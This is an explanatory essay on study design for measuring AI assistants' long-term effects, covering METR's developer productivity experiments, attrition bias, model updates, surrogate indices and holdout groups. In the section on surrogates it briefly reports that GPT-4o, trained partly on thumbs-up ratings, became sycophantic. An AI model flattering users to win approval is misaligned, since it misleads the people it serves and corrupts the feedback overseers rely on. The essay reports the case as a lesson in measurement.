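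Researchers may have to give up some control over what they publish to get access to a workplace. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removal, and did so, but readers can't check the missing evidence. Some companies ask for less control. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, and the company that supplied the records reviewed the paper only for proprietary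 information.

Data protection costs more when the material is sensitive. METR promised its developers that nobody outside the organisation would watch their recordings, but most of the code on their screens was already public because the developers were working on open-source projects. A recording of a doctor's screen shows patients' names and test results. The hospital would need permission to record it, secure storage, and someone to remove identifying details. A long study makes this harder, because researchers who want to link today's diagnoses to patients' records two years later must keep a key that identifies the patients until then.

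The last drawback is delay. A hospital that waits a year for results has either gone without a useful assistant for that year or exposed its patients to a harmful one. This is one reason researchers look for early measurements that can substitute for later ones.

### The price of attrition

If researchers start with 200 participants and lose 10 per cent of those remaining each month, they have about 106 (200 × 0.9⁶) after six months. To finish with 200, they would have to recruit about 376 (200 / 0.9⁶).

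The next table shows the cost of this hypothetical study at $50 an hour. Each participant attends a two-hour session at the start and another at the end of every month until they leave.

| | No attrition | 5% a month | 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits needed for 200 to finish | 200 | 272 | 376 |
| Sessions | 1,400 | 1,641 | 1,962 |
| Payments to participants | $140,000 | $164,000 | $196,000 |

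At $150 an hour, the last figure would be about $588,000. Finding 376 people can also be difficult. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their use of AI, about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. At that rate, recruiting 376 people would take about 18,800 invitations.

Recruiting more people makes up for the smaller sample but not for the bias that arises when some kinds of people are more likely to leave than others. Suppose 200 doctors rate the diagnostic assistant from 1 to 10. At first, 120 doctors give it 8 and 80 give it 4, for an average of 6.4. Over six months, 30 of the satisfied doctors and 64 of the dissatisfied ones leave the study. The remaining 106 give the same ratings as before, but their average is (90 × 8 + 16 × 4) / 106, or 7.4, so satisfaction seems to have risen by a point.

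The size of the error depends on how many people leave and how much they differ from those who stay:

error = share who left × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left)

The bias here is 0.47 × (7.4 − 5.3), or about 1 point. If the researchers recruit 376 doctors and the same proportions leave, the average will still be 7.4, but its standard error will be smaller, so they will be more confident in an estimate that is about 1 point too high.

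Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of dropout. Doctors in the group with the assistant might leave because they dislike it, while doctors in the control group leave because they change jobs. Even if the same number leave each group, the doctors who remain are no longer comparable.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Researchers can pay people to stay. In the invented study, cutting attrition from 10 to 5 per cent a month would save about $32,000, enough to give a $160 bonus to each of the 200 people who finish. This works if the bonus changes who stays without changing how they behave. A doctor who would have given up on the assistant might keep clicking through it for the money, so it is better to pay her for attending the sessions, whether or not she uses the assistant. For a similar reason, Becker and colleagues paid their developers by the hour, because a bonus for each finished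 task could have encouraged them to split up or rush their tasks.

If people leave anyway, researchers can calculate bounds on the average by filling in the missing answers with the lowest possible value and then the highest. In the example, the average is 4.4 if all 94 missing doctors would have answered 1, and 8.6 if all would have answered 10. The true average, 6.4, lies between the two. These bounds need no assumption about why people left, but they widen as more answers go missing, and with nearly half of the sample missing they are too wide to be of much use.

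Weighting gives a more precise answer but requires a stronger assumption. The researchers know each doctor's first rating, so they can count each remaining satisfied doctor as 120 / 90 = 1.33 people and each remaining dissatisfied one as 80 / 16 = 5. The weighted average is 6.4, which is correct, but only because doctors who left had the same opinions as doctors with the same first rating who stayed. If those who left had come to dislike the assistant even more, the weighted average would be too high. Weighting by age or sex would not help if neither were related to satisfaction. The estimate also depends heavily on 16 people who stand in for 80, which makes it about as precise as an unweighted average of 71 people's ratings.

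Researchers can also contact people who left and ask them a few questions. If they reach a random 30 of the 94, and these give an average of 5.3, the estimate for the whole group is (106 × 7.4 + 94 × 5.3) / 200, or 6.4. This assumes that the people who respond resemble those who don't. Contacting people who left is probably the best remedy on a modest budget, because it replaces a guess about them with some data and lets researchers ask why they left. But someone who stopped using the assistant four months ago can't say how well it works now.

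### METR's experiment in early 2025

The developers in METR's first experiment had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. For those tasks, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

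Some tasks are much harder than others, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The relative change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.17 would mean that tasks took about 19 per cent longer. Before adjustment, tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer on average. But these tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19 per cent (confidence interval 2 to 39).

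Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively. If METR had only asked for people's opinions, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

Becker and colleagues think AI could add little because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large. The developers accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI generated in Cursor, and on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Their optimism about AI may also have led them to use it where it didn't help.

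Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. But leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference, and the results showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was roughly 25 per cent faster with AI. Another developer later reported over 100 hours of experience before the study, and including that person's tasks would have brought the estimated speedup for experienced users down to about zero. One or two people are too few to determine what longer use would have done.

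Missing data probably did not cause the slowdown. Developers failed to finish seven tasks assigned to be done without AI and six with it, but those who finished all their tasks still showed a slowdown of 21 per cent. For another 27 tasks, no other member of the project had reviewed the code by the end of the study, so nobody knew how long the developer would spend on corrections. Corrections averaged 9 minutes without AI and 15 with it. Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown assuming an hour of corrections for every unreviewed task done with AI and none for those done without, and then assuming the reverse. It was 14 per cent in one case and 23 in the other. These are not strict bounds, since a correction could take longer than an hour, but they show that the missing reviews matter little.

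The result is therefore good evidence about these developers and the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to unfamiliar or smaller projects, or to later AI. One participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study, because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

### The experiment that began in August 2025

That remark anticipated the main problem with METR's next experiment. It used almost the same design but had 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before. METR (2026) reported the following changes in how long tasks took when AI was allowed.

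| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of these, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but their intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because of problems that a larger sample would not fix.

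By late 2025, many developers were using coding agents and did not want to give them up. More of them refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, so the study lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The lower rate buys three times as many hours for the same budget, but fewer people will accept an inconvenience for it. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the pay and the tools had changed at the same time, so METR can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

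Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her the same time without AI. AI would save 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 50 per cent on the other four, so its average saving is 23 per cent. If she leaves those four out of the experiment, it will find a saving of 5 per cent. That figure is correct for the tasks she submitted, but random assignment cannot show how much time AI would save on the tasks she left out.

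Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time difficult to measure. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task at nine o'clock, spends ten minutes in total checking on it, and works on something else for the other 50 minutes. Both jobs are done at ten. The agent's task took her either ten minutes or an hour, depending on whether she counts the time she spent on it or the time until it was finished. If it would also have taken an hour without AI, she saved either 50 minutes or nothing.

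METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. That is reasonable, since the refusals and the withheld tasks both hide large savings, though how large is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall saving of 6 per cent. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. The developer who benefited most saved 25 per cent.

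TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, that the missing tasks would have shown the larger benefit, and that the missing developers would have gained as much as the participant who gained the most. These assumptions raise the estimated saving to about 20 per cent. TFD notes that this exercise is rough and can't correct for missing data. TFD had also chosen the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference between tasks larger. But the missing developers may have gained more than any participant.

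The change from +19 to −18 per cent among the returning developers is weak evidence of how much AI improved. Only ten of the 16 came back, they chose which tasks to submit, and they had more experience with AI by then.

### Studies without a no-AI group

The more useful AI becomes, the more it costs to have someone work without it. If a task would take a developer two hours with AI and 20 without, comparing two such tasks, one in each condition, would take 22 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that is $1,100, and 91 per cent of it pays for the task done without AI.

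METR has proposed several changes to its design. More people might agree to give up AI for a shorter, more intense experiment, perhaps with higher pay, but such an experiment would reveal less about long-term use. Giving everyone the same task would prevent people from withholding tasks, but METR would then be studying work that the developers did not choose. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also proposes using records of real work, asking better survey questions, and testing what agents can do by themselves.

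METR has since tried some of these methods. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff working with Claude Code. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person actually spent. It measured that time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

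These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The transcripts contain only work for which people chose to use AI, some of which they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Even a true fourfold gain on coding raises a person's total output only 2.5 times if they spend half the day coding and the other half in meetings. The validation also compared the model's estimates with only 34 human ones. But the person with the highest figure kept more than two agents running on average, which suggests that experiments on one task at a time may miss part of what agents can do.

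METR's survey of 349 technical workers was cheaper than an experiment, although it paid most participants, an average of $200 each. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times, whereas METR's experiment had measured a slowdown at around that time. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with such memories. METR's own staff, who knew about the experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR would like to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

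The latest attempt, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave AI to every participant. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The researchers counted only the hours in which the person was active, so they didn't have to decide how to count the time an agent spent working alone.

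Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so it should remain practical as AI improves. But it only measures how much better one model is than another for a single task over eight hours. It can't show how people would do without AI. If a doctor's skills declined equally with both versions of an assistant, for example, the comparison wouldn't detect the decline.

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted coding assistants and agents at different times, so they had a comparison group without asking anyone to give up AI. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output gained less because the code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. An experiment that timed single tasks could easily have missed this extra work. As with any staggered introduction, the comparison will weaken as the last firms adopt AI.

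### When the model changes during the study

The tools in METR's first experiment were soon out of date. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus. In an earlier experiment at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 engineers spent about 21 per cent less time on a realistic task when they had AI. They cautioned that this result, from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024, might not hold for other tools or later dates.

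The model may also change before a longer study ends. If a developer updates its assistant every three months, a 27-month study will cover about nine versions. Researchers can freeze the model, record its changes, or study the service as customers receive it.

Freezing a model means that all participants use the same version throughout the study. If doctors' trust then rises over the year, better software can't be the reason. Kirk and colleagues used a single model throughout their month-long chatbot trial. Researchers can freeze a model if they run it themselves, but otherwise they need the supplier's cooperation. By the time the results appear, they may describe a product that nobody sells any more. Participants may also use newer models at home and become less satisfied with the frozen one. In a hospital, it would be wrong to withhold an update that fixes a dangerous error.

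To record changes to the assistant, researchers need to log which version produced each answer. They also need new participants after each major update, because the original ones have gained experience. Suppose the assistant improves doctors' scores by 10 points in their first month and, after an update, by 16 points in their sixth month. A second group, recruited just after the update, gains 14 points in its first month.

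| | First month of use | Sixth month of use |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | not measured |
| New version | 14 | 16 |

Of the six extra points, four come from the new version and two from experience. This split assumes that the new recruits resemble the original participants and that experience with the old version is as useful as experience with the new one. The second assumption may fail if the new version makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one. Each additional group also costs money, and a supplier may change a model without announcing it.

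Researchers who study the service as delivered let participants receive every update, as ordinary customers do. If they randomly assign people to use the service or go without it, the difference between the groups after a year is a fair estimate of the effect of a year's subscription. But they can't tell which version caused that effect, or be sure the next year's subscription will have the same effect.

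Whether to freeze the AI's version during a long study depends on who needs the results. A psychologist who wants to know whether people check an AI's work less as they become familiar with it should keep the version fixed. A hospital deciding whether to renew its contract should study the service as delivered and log the versions, so it can at least see whether an unexpected drop in performance began with an update.

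## When a short measurement can stand in for a long one

It might take a hospital two years to find out whether a diagnostic assistant weakens its doctors' skills. If something the hospital could measure in the first month predicted the answer, it could decide in the second month whether to keep using the assistant. Researchers call an early measurement used in place of a later outcome a surrogate. Cancer trials, for instance, often use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, because survival takes much longer to measure.

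Psychologists have studied whether brief mental events explain slow changes such as learning. Statisticians have worked out when early data correctly predict a later effect.

### From ten milliseconds to 100 hours

Psychologists often measure effects of about ten milliseconds, while a school course takes about 100 hours. Anderson proposed three theses about how the two are connected. The decomposition thesis is that 100 hours of learning consist of many brief learning events. The relevance thesis is that teachers can get better results by attending to those events. The modelling thesis is that researchers can use a computer model of the mind to work out what the events imply for teaching. The first thesis can be true without the others, just as a bridge consists of atoms but engineers don't use quantum mechanics to design one.

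Anderson's best evidence comes from programs that tutor students in algebra, geometry and programming. Designers split a typical course into about 500 rules, each of which takes a student about ten seconds to apply. The program compares each of a student's steps with these rules to estimate which ones she knows. Researchers could predict how well students did on a complex problem from how well they had learned its parts, which supports decomposition. Students also learned more slowly when feedback came later, after larger chunks of work, and learned better when the program chose problems that practised their weak rules. Both the feedback and the choice of problems depended on a model of the student, so Anderson considers all three theses supported at the ten-second scale.

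The evidence is thinner for shorter events. One experiment tracked students' eye movements because students left about 40 per cent of an algebra tutor's messages unread. If a student made an error and ignored the message about it for ten seconds, a voice told her to read it. Students given prompts like this reached the same level of mastery 20 per cent faster than students using an otherwise identical tutor. This supports the claim that events lasting a few hundred milliseconds, about the length of a glance, are relevant to learning, though Anderson concedes that the prompts may have worked just by making students read more. The tutor used simple triggers to choose the prompts, so the experiment did not test the modelling thesis.

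The closest evidence at the ten-millisecond scale comes from a study in which schoolchildren practised either the 17 or the 19 times table. They then solved 37 per cent of number puzzles that used the table they had practised and 21 per cent of the others. Quick recall seems to help with harder problems, but the researchers did not use tiny differences in recall speed to decide what each child should practise.

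| Length of event | Decomposition | Relevance | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 seconds | supported | supported | supported |
| Hundreds of milliseconds | supported | supported | open |
| About 10 milliseconds | supported | open | open |

Newell expected brief events to matter less, because people with more time act on what they know. Anderson replied that brief events can reveal what a person knows. Two students typed the same correct answer, but their eye movements showed that one had used the algebraic formula while the other had reread the problem and solved it without the formula. Students who used the formula generally solved such problems faster and more successfully. Similarly, eye movements might distinguish a doctor who reads the test results before accepting a proposal from one who doesn't. But they would be evidence only of a doctor's present habits, and a hospital would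 need other data to learn what those habits lead to in two years.

### The dispute over Newell and Card's programme

Newell and Card (1985) urged psychologists who study computer use to rely more on calculation and numerical approximation. They feared that computer scientists would otherwise stop taking psychologists seriously. In *Softening Up Hard Science* (1986), Carroll and Campbell replied that this programme was unmotivated and limited in principle. They wanted research to start from the real problems of giving people better computer tools.

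Carroll (1986), in *Psychology and the User Interface*, pointed out that some of the calculations assumed users make no errors, although measured error rates exceeded 30 per cent. He also cited a study of command languages that used three commands, when realistic systems had ten to a hundred times as many. He suspected that researchers recorded keystroke times because they were easy to collect, and thought designers would learn more from users thinking aloud.

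A later case provided evidence against the critics. Anderson describes a 1993 study in which Gray, John and Atwood analysed telephone operators' brief actions and their equipment's delays. They used this analysis to make surprising predictions about which workstations were better. Tests confirmed the predictions, and the phone company's resulting decision saved it millions of dollars.

Calculation worked there because the company could add up the seconds saved on each call to get the total for a year. A doctor's skill can't be calculated this way, because if she stops practising diagnosis, the decline may not show in anything she does in the first week, however precisely the hospital times her actions. Carroll and Campbell's objection therefore still applies to outcomes that develop slowly.

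### The surrogate index

Statisticians can use early measures in place of a later outcome without knowing how the mind works, if they have suitable past data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. One comes from a short experiment, which records the early measures and who received a treatment but ends before the later outcome appears. The other is a set of past records with the early measures and the later outcome, but not who received the treatment.

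The researchers first use the past records to predict the later outcome from the early measures. They then apply this prediction, the surrogate index, to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for the treated group with that for the control group. In the simplest case, the calculation is

predicted effect = γ₁ × effect on measure 1 + γ₂ × effect on measure 2 + …

Each γ is the change in the later outcome that goes with a one-point difference in that early measure in the past records.

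Suppose a hospital uses one short-term measure, first-week satisfaction with new software. In its past records, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 2.5 more points of diagnostic performance a year later. In a randomized experiment, a new assistant raises first-week satisfaction by 2 points. The predicted effect on diagnostic performance a year later is a gain of 2 × 2.5 = 5 points.

The prediction is right under three assumptions. Let W indicate whether a doctor has the assistant, S her early measures, X what the hospital knew about her beforehand, and Y her later performance. P is the data set she is in, either the experiment (E) or the past records. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

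*Unconfoundedness:* W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, P = E

S(1) and Y(1) are the results a doctor would have with the assistant, and S(0) and Y(0) are the results she would have without it. Among similar doctors, who gets the assistant must be unrelated to these four results, which random assignment ensures.

*Surrogacy:* W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

For early measures to stand in for later performance, doctors with the assistant must later perform the same as doctors without it who have the same background and early measures. In other words, the assistant can affect later performance only through the early measures. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989.

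*Comparability:* P ⊥ Y | S, X

Early measures must predict later performance in the same way in the experiment as in the past records.

### How the prediction can have the wrong sign

If the assistant also reduces how often doctors diagnose patients by themselves, and this loss of practice lowers their performance by 8 points over the year, the true effect is 5 − 8 = −3 points. The hospital would adopt the assistant because of the predicted improvement, and its doctors would perform worse.

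Surrogacy fails in this example because a doctor with the assistant ends the year 8 points below an equally satisfied doctor without it. A larger experiment would only make the estimate of +5 more precise. If the past records predate the assistant, comparability also fails, because no doctor in them lost practice this way.

Measuring more things early can help. If the assistant reduces unaided diagnoses by 20 a week, and each lost diagnosis is associated with a loss of 0.4 points in past records, the index becomes 5 − 20 × 0.4 = −3. But this requires past records of doctors who had little practice, and somebody has to think of measuring practice. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases for past advertisements that were informative, but not for a new one that is clickbait. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website should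 reduce the error.

A prediction can fail even if the early measures capture everything the treatment does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may influence both the early measures and the outcome. Conscientious doctors, for example, might take more readily to new software and also perform better a year later. If this accounts for half of the 2.5 points of performance per point of satisfaction, raising satisfaction by 2 points would add 2.5 points of performance instead of 5. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such unmeasured influences.

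Researchers can't detect these failures from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the later outcome, but they can calculate how much a failure might matter. If the past records are comparable and the hospital is confident that other routes change performance by no more than 4 points in either direction, the true effect lies between +1 and +9. If those routes could change it by 8 points, the true effect could be positive or negative.

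### Tests against known long-term results

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The team set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using past records of 13,725 people at three other sites. The table compares the index with the average effect measured so far, both in percentage points.

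| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the large early effect faded. The average effect to date therefore stayed above the true long-term effect for years, whereas the index came close to the true effect after 18 months.

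However, we know that six quarters were enough only because nine years of results were available for comparison. After one quarter, the index was further from the truth than the simple average, and its standard error of 0.3 points would have made researchers confident in a badly wrong figure. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that evaluators of the next job-training programme could use one of them.

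Online companies have much larger collections of experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the same measure over the first 14 days. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79 per cent also passed at 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65 per cent of all the versions that passed at 63 days, and none that proved significantly harmful.

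The researchers argue that finding 65 per cent of the good versions is enough. Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many experiments (1 / 0.65) to get the same benefit, but two-week tests would allow up to four times as many.

They also report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, but always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant. The 14-day method found no significant effect in about 86.5 per cent of cases, so the two methods can have agreed in at most about 92.5 per cent, which is below the reported figure. The first 14 days also make up 22 per cent of the 63-day outcome, so the early measure was partly predicting data it already included.

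In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), once the researchers had more than a month of data, their surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time, though their size may change a lot. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent later. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the measure they cared about. The exceptions often involved the quality of what people see.

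| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | People spend less time on it | They spend more time after a year |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | It is up after three months |
| Facebook drops some quality signals from its ranking | Impressions are up about 0.4% after a month | Activity is down after two years |

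The experts' experience is useful evidence, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that few systematic results are public. Companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results and keep only important ones running, so they seldom learn whether experiments that start badly would have ended well.

Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments like those used to validate it. Suppose a company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, without giving anyone a reason to stay until day 60. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix evaluated a new early measure using 123 past experiments that resembled the ones it planned to run.

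### Learned blindness to advertisements

Google's work on advertisements shows how researchers can measure slow learning and then predict it. Showing more advertisements earns Google more at once, but people may learn to ignore them. If Google showed 10 per cent more advertisements and clicks on each eventually fell by 12 per cent (invented figures), total clicks would fall by about 3 per cent (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.97), although they would rise in the first week.

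In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) first had to separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing more ads. After showing two groups different numbers of ads for months, they showed both groups the same number. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also gave the new version to a fresh random sample each day and compared that sample with people who had seen the new version all along.

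In ten such experiments, the changes in people's behaviour followed similar curves:

change after t weeks = final change × (1 − exp(−r × t))

Because the learning rate r was about the same each time, an early measurement could be used to estimate the final change. If r were 0.1 a week, people would complete a third of the change in four weeks, so a 2 per cent fall in clicks by then would imply an eventual fall of about 6 per cent.

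Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that users' learning was driven by the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on. Google could therefore predict their long-term reactions from ad quality, which it can measure immediately. It cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for users and the business.

Each data point for this model came from a study of about three months, so even Google had very few. The model worked for changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, but the researchers found changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

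### What transfers to AI assistants

These methods suit a company that makes small changes to an existing chatbot and wants to know how many people will still use it in six months. The company can run many experiments and record the outcome automatically. Sigerson and colleagues mention changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions as a similar problem.

A short measurement is harder to find for a hospital that worries about its doctors' skills. The simplest surrogate would be an early value of the same measure, in this case a test without the assistant after one week. But a doctor with years of experience will hardly have lost any skill by then, so the early effect would be close to zero whether or not a large loss followed. She also keeps using the assistant after the test, and a first-week result cannot capture the effect of the practice she misses in month six. Sigerson and colleagues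 list continuing treatments like this as an unsolved problem because such treatments violate the surrogacy assumption.

To build an index purely from past experiments, researchers need at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures. They have run only a few long trials of AI assistants, and these covered different tasks, people and models. Records from users of last year's model may not be comparable if the new model makes different mistakes.

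Optimizing a product for a surrogate measure can make the surrogate less reliable. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings may have been a reasonable sign of a good answer until the company trained GPT-4o partly on them and the model became sycophantic.

Google's method for separating learning from immediate effects transfers better than its predictions do. A hospital could give half of its doctors the assistant for six months, then switch it off for everyone for a week to compare the two groups' unaided skills. The hospital could then switch the assistant on for everyone to see what the first group had learned about working with it. Daily fresh samples would be less practical, because Google had a huge pool of users, while a hospital would soon run out of doctors who had never used the assistant.

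### Short measurements within long studies

Researchers can also place short measurements inside a long study. Companies do this with holdout groups, which don't get new features while everyone else does. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook use these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long time. A company can run two-week experiments on everyone else and check once a year whether the gains predicted from them have appeared.

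A small holdout group limits the number of people who miss improvements, but it makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 doctors in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the doctors' results. With 50 doctors in the holdout group and 950 outside it, the standard error is 0.145σ, more than twice as large. People may also refuse to work without AI, as METR found with software developers. A holdout group that keeps last year's version might be easier to recruit, but the comparison would measure only the effect of the updates.

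Researchers can also use measurement bursts, in which they test people several times within a few days and repeat the burst every few months. If a doctor's score varies by 6 points from day to day, the difference between one test in January and one in July has a standard error of 6 × √2, or 8.5 points. Five tests in each month reduce this to 3.8 points. A burst during a week without the assistant can also show how quickly a doctor's unaided performance recovers, which helps distinguish a lost skill from a lost habit.

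The two-week study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues resembled a single burst. Chatbot users rated the same conversations twice and answered a short survey each day. They consistently agreed with the chatbots' answers and acted on them, even when they felt the answers had influenced their thinking less. Repeating the survey months later could show whether this pattern lasts. But one participant said the study had made her more aware of her AI use, so frequent questions may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure.

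The second ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy after ChatGPT described it, then learned that the policy no longer existed, which no rating at the time of the conversation could have reflected.

Forty-four hours may be enough to judge a restaurant recommendation, but not career advice. A developer could pick conversations at random and ask users to rate them again after two days, a month and six months, instead of waiting for a related email.

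The developer could then use these later ratings to correct the instant ones. For example, if flattering answers lose a point within a month and blunt ones lose nothing, it could subtract a point from the instant ratings of flattering answers. It would need to collect later ratings again after each major update, because users may at first overrate the new model's answers for a different reason.
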